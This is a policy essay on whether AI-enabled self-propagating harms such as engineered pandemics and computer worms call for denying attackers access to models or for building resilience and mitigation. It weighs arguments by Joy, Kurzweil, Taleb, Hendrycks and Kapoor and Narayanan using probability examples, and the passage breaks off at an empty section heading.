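# Self-propagating and bounded harms: when to prevent attacks and when to limit their damage

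## What prevention, mitigation and self-propagating harm mean

A self-propagating harm is one that each affected person or machine can pass to others with no further work by the attacker. The standard examples are contagious diseases and computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one machine to the next. The size of a bounded harm depends on what the attacker puts in or aims at, so more damage takes more attacks. The distinction matters in AI policy because AI models may help people carry out attacks of either kind. Governments and companies can try to keep dangerous models out of attackers' hands (prevention), or they can assume that some attackers will get them and work on limiting the damage (mitigation). One argument is that the choice should depend on the type of harm, with prevention for self-propagating harms, because a single successful attack is enough for them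 to spread, and ordinary defences for bounded ones.

### The cost of the next casualty

In one hypothetical attack, someone releases a toxic chemical in an office building where 300 people work. In another, someone infects five people with a contagious disease. To harm more people, the chemical attacker has to obtain more of the chemical, pick another building and get inside it, and each step gives the police another chance to notice. Each further casualty takes about as much effort as the earlier ones, perhaps more, since other buildings will by then have guards at the door. The disease attacker needs to do nothing more to cause a sixth case or a six-thousandth, because the first five people infect their families and colleagues, who infect others.

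In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, worried about engineered organisms, robots and very small machines that could copy themselves. He wrote, "A bomb is blown up only once - but one bot can become many". In *An Interview with Bill Joy*, with Casey Walker that same year, he used influenza to explain. When one person sneezes on another, the second person's body makes more of the virus. By contrast, a factory has to make each bomb and somebody has to set it off.

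Joy also thought, in 2000, that self-copying programs on computer networks were a nuisance that at worst disabled a machine or took down a network. Whether he was right depends on the record of worms, but his view shows that the definition doesn't cover severity. A harm's ability to spread affects how many victims it has, but not necessarily how badly each one is hurt. The common cold spreads very easily and is usually mild, while a nuclear bomb can destroy a city even though it is bounded in the sense used here.

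Common-cause harm strikes many places at once through a shared weakness, without copying itself. It can look as if it is spreading. Suppose thousands of shops take card payments through one company, and an attacker breaks into that company. All the shops' tills stop working in the same minute, but no shop passed the fault to another. The harm is limited to the payment company's customers, and the attacker would have to start again to reach anyone else.

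Epidemiologists measure spread with the reproduction number, R, the average number of new cases that one case causes. An epidemic grows while R is above 1 and shrinks while it is below 1 (Vegvari, Abbott and colleagues, 2021, *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R*). With an R of 2, one case leads to 2 new cases, those lead to 4, those lead to 8, and the tenth round of transmission adds 1,024.

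With an R of one half, each round of infections is half the size of the last. An attacker who infects 100 people causes 50 more cases, then 25, then 12 or so, and the outbreak ends at about 200. The disease counts as self-propagating because it passes from person to person, but its toll still depends on how many people the attacker infected at the start. To double the toll, the attacker would have to infect twice as many people. A spreading attack is frightening when R is above 1, and a disease can pass from person to person without reaching that level.

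Vegvari and colleagues stress that R depends on the make-up of the population and on whatever people do that brings them into infectious contact, as well as on the germ itself. The same disease could have an R above 1 in a crowded city and below 1 there a month later, once people have changed their habits. Most of the case for fighting an outbreak after it has started depends on being able to change R.

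### Three meanings of "without limit"

The claim that a spreading harm has no limit can mean three different things, and an argument that works for one of them can fail for the others.

In the weakest sense, harm is self-propagating if it grows without further effort from the attacker. Joy had this in mind when he told Walker that the harm can go far beyond the scale of the initial act. Anything with an R above 1 is self-propagating in this sense, regardless of where its growth stops.

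A stronger meaning is that the spread stops only when it has reached the whole population. Joy did not go that far, and said in the same interview that a self-copying creation would spread until "it reaches some sort of limit". In the simplest models, an epidemic reaches that limit before everyone has caught the disease. As people recover and become immune, more of each sick person's contacts are with people who cannot catch it, and R falls. Vegvari and colleagues calculate that a disease with a starting R of 2 would infect about 80% of the population if nothing were done about it. Huang and Morris (2025), in *Infectious Disease Modeling*, also conclude from the standard equations that an epidemic ends because too few people are still infectious, while some of the population has never caught the disease. The difference between most people and everyone matters a good deal when the argument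 is about human extinction, and infection is not the same as death.

The strongest meaning of self-propagating harm is irrecoverable loss. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) base their whole argument on this meaning in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They wrote about genetically modified crops rather than attacks, but they drew an early version of this report's distinction, separating "localized non-spreading impacts" from "propagating impacts resulting in irreversible and widespread damage". They accept cost-benefit analysis and mitigation for local harms, because a miscalculation can do only limited damage. For harms that spread and cannot be undone, they want precaution to override everything else.

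Their reason is what they call ruin, an irreversible loss such as a gambler losing the entire stake or a species dying out. They argue that if the destruction lasts forever, the harm is infinite, and any chance of it above zero outweighs any finite benefit. They add that small risks add up over repeated exposures. Someone who takes a one-in-ten-thousand risk of ruin ten thousand times has about a 63% chance of being ruined.

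Taleb and colleagues' category combines two properties, spread and permanence, that don't always occur together. Colds spread around the world every year, and nearly everybody recovers. A bulldozer that flattens the last colony of a rare orchid causes a permanent loss without anything spreading. Taleb and colleagues could answer that in a tightly connected world, losses usually become total by spreading. That may be true of some threats, but somebody has to show it for each one. The argument from infinite harm depends entirely on permanence. A person who has shown only that a disease grows without further effort has shown a large but finite harm, which still has to be weighed against the drawbacks of restricting a technology.

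### Where each measure acts

Policies are easier to compare when the steps of an AI-assisted attack are listed in order. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes five: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Its running example is spear phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages aimed at particular people. The table below uses the paper's phishing examples and adds a disease for comparison. The right-hand column gives measures that act just before each step.

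| Step | Spear phishing | Released disease | Measures just before the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds a capable AI model | The same | The company leaves out the dangerous capability |
| Diffusion | A criminal gains use of the model | An attacker gains use of the model | Staged release; cutting off customers who break the rules |
| Use | The criminal writes messages to a firm's staff | The attacker prepares a release with the model's help | Keeping needed resources out of reach; threat of punishment |
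| Initial harm | The criminal gets into the firm's files | The first people fall ill | Staff training; cleaner indoor air |
| Impact | A foreign state buys weapons secrets, and people die | The first people infect others, who infect others | Planting false documents; isolation and treatment |

Bernardi and colleagues call measures before the first two steps "capability-modifying" and all later measures "adaptation". Adaptation takes as given what AI can do and who has it. They divide it into avoidance (making harmful use harder or costlier), defence (making harmful use less likely to succeed) and remedy (reducing the damage after it succeeds).

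Their chain fits a phishing attack better than an outbreak. Each step of a phishing attack happens once, but in an outbreak the last step keeps repeating the one before it, because each infected person is a new source of initial harm to someone else. Cleaner indoor air lowers the chance that the attacker infects anyone, and then lowers the chance of infection at every later meeting between sick and healthy people. Spread increases the value of remedies even more. By the time a company starts cleaning up after a theft of its files, most of the loss may already have happened, whereas when a health service isolates the first ten patients, nearly all the potential victims are still uninfected. So spread raises the value of acting late in the chain, even though it seems to be a reason for acting early, if anyone can act fast enough.

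*Denying access* means keeping potential attackers from obtaining a dangerous capability, such as an AI model that can help with an attack. *Mitigation* means reducing the damage from attacks by people who already have the capability. It consists of hardening and response. *Hardening* means making changes before an attack so that it fails or spreads less, such as patching software or cleaning indoor air. *Response* means acting after an attack has begun, through detection, isolation, treatment and repair. "Prevention" is a looser term because it covers both denying access and hardening that makes an attack fail.

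"Mitigation" has the opposite sense in climate policy, where, as Bernardi and colleagues note, it means dealing with the problem at its source by cutting emissions. The counterpart to cutting emissions here would be denying access.

A developer can deny access to an open-weight model only until releasing it, because anyone can then download its parameters and run it beyond the developer's control. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody can recall such a model after release, and users can remove its safeguards far more easily than those of a model that stays on its developer's servers. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can prepare.

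### The dispute over DNA screening

"Resilience" is the term that causes the most confusion. Here, as in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it means how well a society can resist harm, absorb it, recover and adapt. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is hard to classify.

Laboratories buy custom-made DNA from specialist companies. Under a screening system, the company checks each order for sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and checks who the customer is, before shipping. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan describe the policy that the White House issued on November 5, 2026. Anyone who takes federal money for life-sciences research will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must screen orders, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records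 for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and does not bind privately funded buyers.

DNA synthesis screening exists to keep a material away from an attacker, which sounds like denying access. The Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* treats it that way, calling synthetic DNA "the highest-leverage chokepoint in the biological threat chain". Yet several writers who favour resilience over restriction count screening as part of their own approach. Toner lists it first among her examples of defensive measures for biosecurity, which she contrasts with "nonproliferation", her word for a long-term effort to stop dangerous models from spreading. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan also treat screening as a resilience measure in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.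 They define resilience as the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, which doesn't fit screening well, because a refused order leaves no harm to withstand. They also criticise nonproliferation for depending on a single chokepoint. Screening is a chokepoint too, though they propose it as one barrier among several.

Official and academic surveys also use these terms inconsistently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists screening in a table of resilience measures, under "Resist", in the same row as quarantines and vaccine stockpiles. Under Bernardi and colleagues' definitions, screening would count as avoidance, a form of adaptation, because it limits access to a key resource. They reserve "resilience" for a society's capacity to adapt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists goals for improving resilience that include work on both "the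 supply chains upstream" and "the resilience strategies downstream", so it uses "resilience" for both the whole list and part of one item on it.

Whether a measure counts as prevention or mitigation depends mostly on where one starts measuring. Screening comes late if one starts from the AI model, because the attacker already has the model's help, and early if one starts from the outbreak, because nobody is ill yet. Both descriptions are accurate, but the choice between them can settle an argument about resilience in advance. Someone who counts screening as resilience can credit resilience with stopping an engineered pandemic when a supplier stopped it by refusing to ship. Counting screening as denying access can instead make resilience look weaker than its supporters intend, since they never proposed to do without screening.

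A fairer test here is how much a measure helps after a pathogen has been released. Clean air and treatment still work then, but DNA synthesis screening does very little. The *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, published by the biotechnology magazine GEN in June 2026, calls for suppliers to keep screening records, partly because these might help investigators trace the source, but tracing it would not cure anyone. Since the argument about spreading harms depends on what happens after a single attack gets through, screening belongs with measures that deny access, in this case to materials rather than models. It is consistent to support restricting one and not the other, as Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan do in favouring DNA screening while being wary of lasting restrictions on models.

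With these terms defined, the question is whether a harm's ability to spread by itself is enough to decide between denying access and mitigating the harm.

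## The case for denying access to anything that can start a spreading attack

Anyone who thinks that spread is enough to decide the matter needs four premises:

1. Many people will attempt an attack.
2. Each attempt has some chance of success.
3. One success causes a loss that later effort cannot limit.
4. Denying access cuts the chance of success more than any other measure can.

Governments and companies should therefore deny access to anything that can start a spreading attack. This conclusion does not apply to bounded harms, because an attacker who succeeds once has to start again to do more damage, which gives defenders time to respond.

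The first two premises are also true of shoplifting. Shops face thousands of attempts and some succeed, but shopkeepers tolerate this because each theft costs them only the price of the goods. The conclusion therefore depends on the third premise, that nobody can limit the loss after an attack succeeds. The fourth premise often goes unstated, perhaps because it sounds obvious that attackers can't use what they don't have. But the argument needs it, because the other three show only that somebody should make success less likely, and there are several ways to do that. For example, cleaner air in public buildings lowers the chance that a released disease infects anyone, without denying the attacker access to anything.

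### One success in a hundred attempts

Suppose 100 groups each attempt one attack, and each attack has a 1% chance of success. The chance that all of them fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. That leaves about a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, even though defenders stop 99 of every 100 attacks on average.

People often put this as a slogan that attackers need to succeed only once, while defenders must win every time. After its bomb in a Brighton hotel failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984, the IRA told her government that the IRA had to be lucky only once, while the government would have to be lucky always. But a hotel bomb is a bounded harm, and the threat was chilling because death is final, not because the harm could spread.

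When losses are small and fixed, the 63% chance of at least one success matters much less. If each success costs $10 million, 100 attempts with a 1% chance of success each have an expected loss (the average over many repetitions) of $10 million. Halving either the chance of success or the damage per success reduces that to $5 million, so a sensible defender buys whichever is cheaper.

Now suppose that one success starts an epidemic costing $1 trillion, and that a second adds nothing because the first has already done all the possible damage. With a 63% chance of at least one success, the expected loss is about $634 billion. If spending on response can't limit the damage once the epidemic starts, defenders can reduce the expected loss only by making success less likely. Halving each group's chance to 0.5% lowers the overall chance only to 39%. To lower it to 1%, defenders would have to cut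 each group's chance to about one in 10,000.

If response can halve the damage, though, it would save $317 billion, compared with $240 billion from halving each group's chance. So the arithmetic supports prevention only if the third premise is true, which depends on how real outbreaks and worms behave.

The 63% figure also holds only if the attempts succeed or fail independently. If all 100 groups used the same method, and it worked either for all of them or for none, the chance of any success could be as low as 1%. Groups that take the same advice from the same AI model might well succeed or fail together.

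### Giving up the research

Joy expected attempts to become common because the means would become easy to obtain. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to need large facilities. He thought genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of molecules) would need none of these, putting "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" within the reach of small groups. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later generalised a similar worry in his vulnerable world hypothesis.

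Joy then considered defences and rejected them. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed an immune system for the planet, made of tiny machines that would destroy any dangerous replicators that got loose. Joy objected that it could attack the living world it was supposed to protect, as a person's immune system sometimes attacks the body. He thought defences against engineered organisms would have the same problem. He argued that the technologies were too powerful for anyone to build shields in time, and that the side effects of building shields would be at least as dangerous as the threat.

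Joy thought the only option left was relinquishment, which meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". This goes further than keeping a finished technology away from criminals, because nobody would have it. His precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally. By Joy's account, the United States saw that such weapons took enormous effort to create but would then be easy to copy, so its own research could end up arming terrorists. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972, but the Soviet Union signed it and kept making the weapons in secret. Joy admitted that compliance would be harder to check for technologies that companies develop for profit. He wanted inspection on an unprecedented scale and scientists willing to report their colleagues.

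The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, replied that defences could keep up. Joy's case against defences is thin. He asserts that they will come too late without comparing how long an attack and a defence would each take to develop. His main historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan of the 1980s to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles, which critics said would always let a few percent through. Such a shield is useless because each warhead can destroy a city, not because missiles copy themselves, so the example shows only that some bounded harms are too large to accept even once.

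### A decision chart for dangerous technologies

A more recent version of the argument deals with AI directly. In Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, an AI safety researcher and two technology executives propose a national security policy for advanced AI. It includes a decision chart for dual-use technologies, meaning those with both civilian and destructive uses. The chart's first question is whether the technology gives the advantage to attackers or to defenders. If it favours attackers, the next question is whether the harm would be localized or scalable. The answers lead to these recommendations:

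| | Localized harm | Scalable harm |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders have the advantage | Let it spread widely | Let it spread widely |
| Attackers have the advantage | Debatable | Limit its spread |

Hendrycks and colleagues put biology in the bottom right-hand corner of the chart. They argue that cures take longer to develop than new threats, and that a germ's rapid copying increases the damage before countermeasures are ready. This claim about speed is weaker than the premise that later effort cannot limit the loss. If vaccines and treatments arrived much faster, the same germ could belong elsewhere on the chart.

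They also put attacks on power grids and water systems there, because much of the software that runs them goes for years without security updates. Defenders have to find every flaw, because an attacker needs only one. Damage to one town's transformer doesn't spread to the next town's, but "scalable" covers any harm that an attacker could make very large, whether by spread, through a shared weakness or by repeating the attack with automated tools. The chart therefore isn't really a rule about self-propagation. Hendrycks and colleagues also don't leave every bounded harm to mitigation, since they call the localized cases debatable. They note that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is much harder to attack. Quick patching can therefore change the answer to the chart's first question.

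They favor denying access because they think threats don't work well on terrorists. In their view, governments can deter one another from reckless AI projects by threatening sabotage, but rogue actors are less predictable, so governments have to limit what those actors can do. They propose tracking advanced AI chips, protecting the parameters of powerful models from theft, and building safeguards into the models the public uses. This is a fair argument against relying on punishment, but they don't compare denying access with better vaccines or faster patching, except to claim that attackers currently have the advantage.

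### Two types of risk

Taleb and colleagues give the most general version of this argument. Under their precautionary principle, an action that might cause severe harm worldwide should not go ahead unless its proposers show with near-certainty that it is safe. They apply the principle only where ruin is possible, and they sort risks into two types. The left-hand and middle columns below list seven of their twelve contrasts in their own wording.

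| Standard risk management | Precautionary approach | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| Localized harm | Systemic ruin | Part of the system suffers, or all of it is lost |
| Nuanced cost-benefit | Avoid at all costs | Weigh gains against losses, or refuse outright |
| Recoverable | Irreversible | The damage heals, or it never does |
| Independent factors | Interconnected factors | Failures stay separate, or one brings on others |
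| Thin tails | Fat tails | Many small events make up the total, or one huge event does |
| Evidence based | Precautionary | Learn from past harm, or act before there is any |
| Evolved | Human-made | Long trial and error has tested it, or nothing has |

Body weight has a thin-tailed distribution. No adult weighs as much as ten average adults, so the heaviest person in a crowd hardly changes its total weight. Wealth is fat-tailed, and one person can own more than the poorest two billion together. Taleb and colleagues think that harms in a tightly connected world are distributed like wealth. If so, years of mild losses are a poor guide to the size of the next one, as banks discovered in 2008 after two decades of apparent stability. People can't learn from experience to avoid ruin, because they would have to be ruined first.

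This is a good reason not to be reassured by the fact that nobody has yet started a pandemic with an AI model's help. The table is less useful for threats that fit partly in each column. A computer worm is human-made and spreads through interconnected machines, but the owners can usually wipe them and restore their files, so it is unclear whether a government should apply cost-benefit analysis to worms or avoid them no matter what.

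The statistician Andrew Gelman (2015) was broadly sympathetic to the paper and thought its useful idea was correlated risk. Car crashes kill people more or less independently, whereas an asteroid impact or a world war would kill many at once, and he agreed that policy should treat the two differently. But an asteroid does not copy itself, so if correlation is what matters, harms with a common cause deserve the same precautions as contagious ones, and the line between self-propagating and bounded harm is in the wrong place. Gelman was also wary of talk about the "burden of proof", which tends to lead people to count the risks on only one side of a decision.

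### What an infinite cost would forbid

The ruin argument counts permanent, total loss as infinitely bad. The neurologist Steven Novella tested this with a thought experiment in *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014), in which physicists could give the world cheap, clean fusion power at a one-in-a-trillion risk of creating a black hole that swallows the Earth. Novella would go ahead, but the ruin argument would forbid it however small the risk.

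Taleb and colleagues would answer that people who accept one such gamble will keep accepting more until one goes wrong. That point is serious when each gamble carries a risk of one in ten thousand, but at one in a trillion, even a million such experiments would carry a combined risk of only about one in a million. Some advocates of tight controls on AI also accept a threshold above zero. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton put the highest acceptable risk at about three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend staying near Compton's figure for the risk of losing control of AI.

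Infinity causes a worse problem when both choices carry a risk. In *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis for the US National Institutes of Health, Selgelid (2016) uses invented numbers to weigh up research that makes germs more dangerous in order to study them. If scientists refuse to do the research, there is a 10% chance that a natural influenza pandemic kills 100 million people, so the expected number of deaths is 10 million. If they go ahead, they may find ways to reduce the deaths from a natural pandemic, but there is a 1.1% chance that an accident or misuse starts one, including a 0.06% chance of one that kills 2.5 billion. The expected number of deaths is then 9.66 million.

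On these numbers, going ahead saves 340,000 lives on average, while refusing avoids the worst outcome. But if a pandemic counts as ruin, both choices have infinite expected harm, so the calculation can't rank them. Making ruin less likely without ruling it out doesn't change the result, because infinity times one in a million is as large as infinity times a half. Some attackers will probably get through even if access is denied, so the ruin argument, taken literally, gives no reason to prefer denying access to doing nothing.

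A defender of the argument could drop the multiplication and say that people should choose the course with the lowest chance of ruin. That is more sensible, but it requires an estimate for every course, including the cautious one. The agricultural economist Jayson Lusk makes a related complaint in *GMOs and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). He compares the case against modified crops to an experiment without a control group, because it leaves out how risky the alternatives are. Refusing to develop a technology can also lead to a disaster that the technology would have prevented. The philosopher Neil Manson has made a version of this objection, which the study notes *Pascal's Wager* trace to Blaise Pascal's argument for believing in God. Pascal reasoned that any chance of an infinite reward justifies belief, and critics replied that some other god might offer the same reward for believing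 in him instead.

One reader who commented on Gelman's post disputed the claim that extinction would be an infinite loss. Each lifetime contains a finite amount of good, so if the number of future lives is finite, the loss would be enormous but finite. Suppose it were ten trillion lives. A trillion-to-one risk of extinction would then mean an expected loss of ten lives, and Novella's fusion experiment could easily be worth that. A one-in-a-thousand risk would mean an expected loss of ten billion lives, and hardly anything would justify it.

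We can treat a catastrophe as worse than an ordinary loss without treating it as infinitely bad. Selgelid describes a gamble on one roll of a die, in which a six loses $100,000 and any other number wins $20,001. The average gain is 83 cents, but almost everyone would be foolish to play, because it is reasonable to give extra weight to a disaster from which one can't recover. He also thinks that always choosing the option with the least bad worst case goes too far, since it ignores how likely each worst case is and what people give up to avoid it.

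### Crops and reactors

Taleb and colleagues expected the objection that their principle would paralyse everyone, and replied that it applies only to systemic harm. Crossing the road falls under ordinary risk management because a pedestrian who steps in front of a car does not cause other pedestrians to do the same. Taleb and colleagues add that nature has survived trillions of small variations, which is good evidence that everyday actions carry no risk of ruin.

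The reply works for roads but doesn't settle the harder cases, in which acting and refusing to act both carry a systemic risk. Some of those cases involve precautions. Taleb and colleagues themselves warn that people who intervene to prevent ruin may create new systemic risks, and they would rather remove the source of a threat than add a remedy. But sometimes the source can't be removed. An Asian fungus nearly wiped out the American chestnut in the 20th century, and the philosopher Giovanni Tagliabue points out in *Nassim Taleb’s Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped “GMO” pseudo-category* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015) that a genetic modification could help bring the tree back. A ban on modified plants would block a remedy for a harm that has already spread.

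The reply also depends heavily on who decides which harms are systemic. Taleb and colleagues include genetically modified crops because they can breed with wild plants and then can't be separated from them, and because nearly everyone eats products made from American maize. They leave nuclear energy to cost-benefit analysis, at least in small quantities, because scientists have studied its dangers thoroughly and an accident does most of its damage locally. Even a sympathetic summary, Resilience's *Ruin is forever*, leaves open whether the Fukushima reactors would count as small, since the accident had slight effects around the world.

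Biologists and their allies objected strongly. Tagliabue (2015), in *The nonsensical GMO pseudo-category and a precautionary rabbit hole*, a letter to *Nature Biotechnology*, denied that genetically modified crops form a single class of risk. He compared two potatoes that lack the same kind of starch. Breeders made one by transferring genes and the other by causing random mutations, but only the first counts as genetically modified. He saw no reason why only the first should threaten the planet. He added that no crop can spread uncontrollably across the world. Novella made a similar point about invasive species, which do spread and can devastate an ecosystem, but usually leave a changed ecosystem behind. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb’s odd views on GMOs*, the risk writer David Ropeik accepted the general principle but found no good evidence that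 modified crops threaten ruin.

The critics seem to have the stronger argument. Taleb and colleagues show that modified genes can travel and that many people eat the crops, but neither fact shows how the crops could destroy a food supply or an ecosystem. They answer specialists by saying that nobody consults a carpenter about the odds at roulette. Gelman liked the comparison, but one of his readers replied that anyone who wants to know whether a particular wheel is fair needs to find out how it was built.

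None of this counts against applying the principle to contagious disease. Tagliabue himself wrote that a comparison between radioactive pollution and dangerous microbes "might have made some sense". Unlike a potato, a germ that passes between people has a known way of reaching millions. But people who study germs and software would have to judge whether a particular germ or program could cause permanent and total loss.

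### Whether denying access does the most

Even if a certain spreading attack must never succeed, denying access may not be the best way to stop it. With the 100 groups that each have a 1% chance, the chance of at least one success falls from 63% to just under 10% if controls on AI models cause 90 of the groups to give up. It falls by about the same amount if everyone can use the models but hardening cuts each group's chance to 0.1%. The choice has to depend on what each measure can achieve in practice and what its downsides are.

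Joy favours denying access because he expects defences to lag behind, and Hendrycks and colleagues do so for the same reason. Taleb and colleagues support this less clearly than their language about ruin suggests. Where possible, they would harden the system with "boundaries, barriers and separations" that keep a shock from spreading through all of it, so that people can go on experimenting and making local mistakes. Where nobody can build such barriers, they want strict scrutiny of the risky action itself. However, their preference for removing the source of a threat comes closer to denying access.

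The people who control access also have to win every time. Joy observed that ideas, unlike uranium, can be copied by anyone: "Once they are out, they are out." He meant this as a reason never to develop dangerous ideas, but it is equally true of an AI model's parameters. If a company stops 99 attempts to steal them but fails to stop the hundredth, it permanently loses control of the model, and the thief can pass it on to everyone the company had kept out.

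## The case for relying on resilience even when harms spread

People who favor resilience expect dangerous models to leak and attackers to get the capabilities eventually, whatever companies and governments do. They would therefore put most of the effort into making attacks fail or do less damage. They think defenders can limit the losses even after a spreading attack succeeds.

### Kurzweil's computer viruses

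In *Promise and Peril*, a reply to Joy's article, Kurzweil (2000) accepted much of it. He agreed that an ordinary biotechnology laboratory would soon have the means to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. But he thought that if scientists abandoned whole fields, the work would continue underground, and the only experts would be terrorists and other irresponsible people.

Kurzweil's evidence that defences could keep up was the computer virus, which had not existed a few decades earlier. When viruses first appeared, some people feared they would become sophisticated enough to destroy the networks they spread through. Instead, he wrote, an "immune system" had developed in response and largely worked. He estimated that the damage from self-copying software was much less than a tenth of 1% of the benefit people get from computers and the links between them.

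Kurzweil did not show how he reached that figure. Even if it was right, it was an average over a short history, and if such losses have fat tails, as Taleb and colleagues think, one bad year could change it a lot. We also can't tell from it how much the defences limited the damage, since many virus writers may not have been trying to do much harm.

Success against computer viruses doesn't show that Joy was wrong to fear organisms and machines that could do "substantial damage in the physical world". He had dismissed self-copying software as a nuisance.

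Kurzweil anticipated this objection. He agreed that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, and claimed that this strengthened his case. Because viruses aren't deadly, more people are willing to write and release them, and everybody else is fairly relaxed about stopping them. He expected the response to be "vastly more intense" if something could kill on a large scale.

He is probably right that fewer people would release something deadly. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says the first question to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. Most people don't want to do it, and those who do rarely have the biological expertise. But a small number of attackers is less comforting when one success could cause a pandemic. In the earlier example, cutting the number of groups from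 100 to 10 still left almost a 10% chance of at least one success. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worries that AI will supply the missing expertise. Transformer quotes his fear that if malicious people of ordinary ability have an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it".

Kurzweil's claim about the response is weaker, because an intense response can still come too late. If the number of infected people doubles every three days, a health service that starts 30 days late faces about 1,000 times as many cases, and ten times the budget won't make up for that. The outcome therefore depends a good deal on what governments do before an attack, when there are no deaths to alarm them.

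In 2005, five years after predicting a vastly more intense response, Kurzweil was asking governments to begin one, which suggests that he had stopped counting on it to come about by itself. That year, scientists published the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed about 50 million people. Kurzweil and Joy (2005) objected in *A recipe for destruction*, a joint article for the *New York Times*. The Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil Joy protest risky natural nanomachine recipe publication* quotes their call for international agreements to limit such publications and for "a new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against viruses. Kurzweil also wanted to deny would-be attackers access to information, and The Kurzweil Library's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’* reports that he wanted the genome taken off the web.

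This was less of a reversal than it looks, because Kurzweil had already supported "fine-grained" relinquishment in 2000, including a proposed rule against building machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment. He also liked a design that made such machines fetch their copying instructions from a secure central computer, though he noted this was impossible for living things. He and Joy disagreed mainly about how much research to give up.

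### Changing the surroundings

Kurzweil wrote mostly about technical defences. Brown and Duguid (2001) argued in *Don't Count Society Out* that Joy had overlooked laws, customs, professional bodies and public protest, all of which affect how a technology develops. They recalled a physicist who predicted in 1940 that uranium would soon heat people's homes and power their cars, but who hadn't considered the cost, the politics or how neighbours would react. By their account, Thomas Malthus made a similar mistake in the 18th century when he calculated that the human population could be 256 times larger by 2000, by which time it had grown about sixfold.

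They argued that nothing copies itself without help from its surroundings. A tropical seaweed that escaped from aquariums spread across the sea floor off France and California because it had no predators there and the other seaweeds couldn't organise against it, as people can. People have often changed their surroundings to stop germs from spreading, by washing their hands, mostly giving up spitting in public, and making rules about burying the dead and reporting infectious diseases. Computer users can disconnect from a network to stop a virus from spreading, and the same network can carry the cure and help investigators find the person who released the virus.

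This fits Vegvari and colleagues' finding that R depends on people's behaviour as well as on the germ. But Brown and Duguid were answering Joy's fear of human extinction, which is an easier task than a health minister's, who must also prevent epidemics that most people would survive. They argued that containing a self-copying threat is almost certainly easier than wiping out humanity with one. They accepted that the new technologies might still cause "a good deal of destruction", and their argument does not rule out an epidemic that kills 50 million people.

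Brown and Duguid's main example of society slowing a technology was genetically modified food, which protesters, boycotts and regulators had kept off the market in many places. That is closer to denying access than to cleaning up afterwards. They also admitted that changing the surroundings can go wrong. The insecticide DDT worked against malarial mosquitoes but did lasting damage to other species, and Malthus's exaggerated fears gave governments an excuse for harsh laws against the poor. They worried that exaggerating new threats could make civil liberties seem dispensable.

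### Fighting worms without restricting computers

Kapoor and Narayanan apply the argument to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet that will take decades to change the economy. Their case about attacks depends on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on whether people can give defenders the advantage. It doesn't depend on the slow pace of economic change, because a criminal can start using a model without waiting for a company to reorganise itself.

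Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that developers can build a model that is useful but impossible to misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. The attacker combines many harmless-looking steps into an attack, and only the attacker sees the whole plan. Kapoor and Narayanan would therefore stop the fraud later, with email filters, browsers that block malicious websites and staff training.

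In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan use worms as their main historical example. Worms did billions of dollars of damage, they point out, yet governments didn't respond by restricting access to computers or the internet. Software companies paid outsiders to report flaws (bug bounties), tested their programs automatically, made browsers and operating systems safer, and got better at patching. Some of the automated testing tools could find flaws on a scale no human could match, and anybody could download them for free. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan ask why language models should call for extraordinary measures if defenders coped with those tools.

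Whether these defences stopped the worms depends on the record of particular outbreaks. Even if they did, the comparison is a little unfair to the other side, because Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep only the most dangerous capabilities away from attackers, not to keep everyone away from AI. The closest equivalent in computer security is keeping a newly discovered flaw secret until the software company has fixed it, which researchers often do. The comparison also works less well for disease, because a company can send the same repair to a million machines overnight, but a new vaccine takes months to develop and test and then has to be given to each person.

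### One barrier or several

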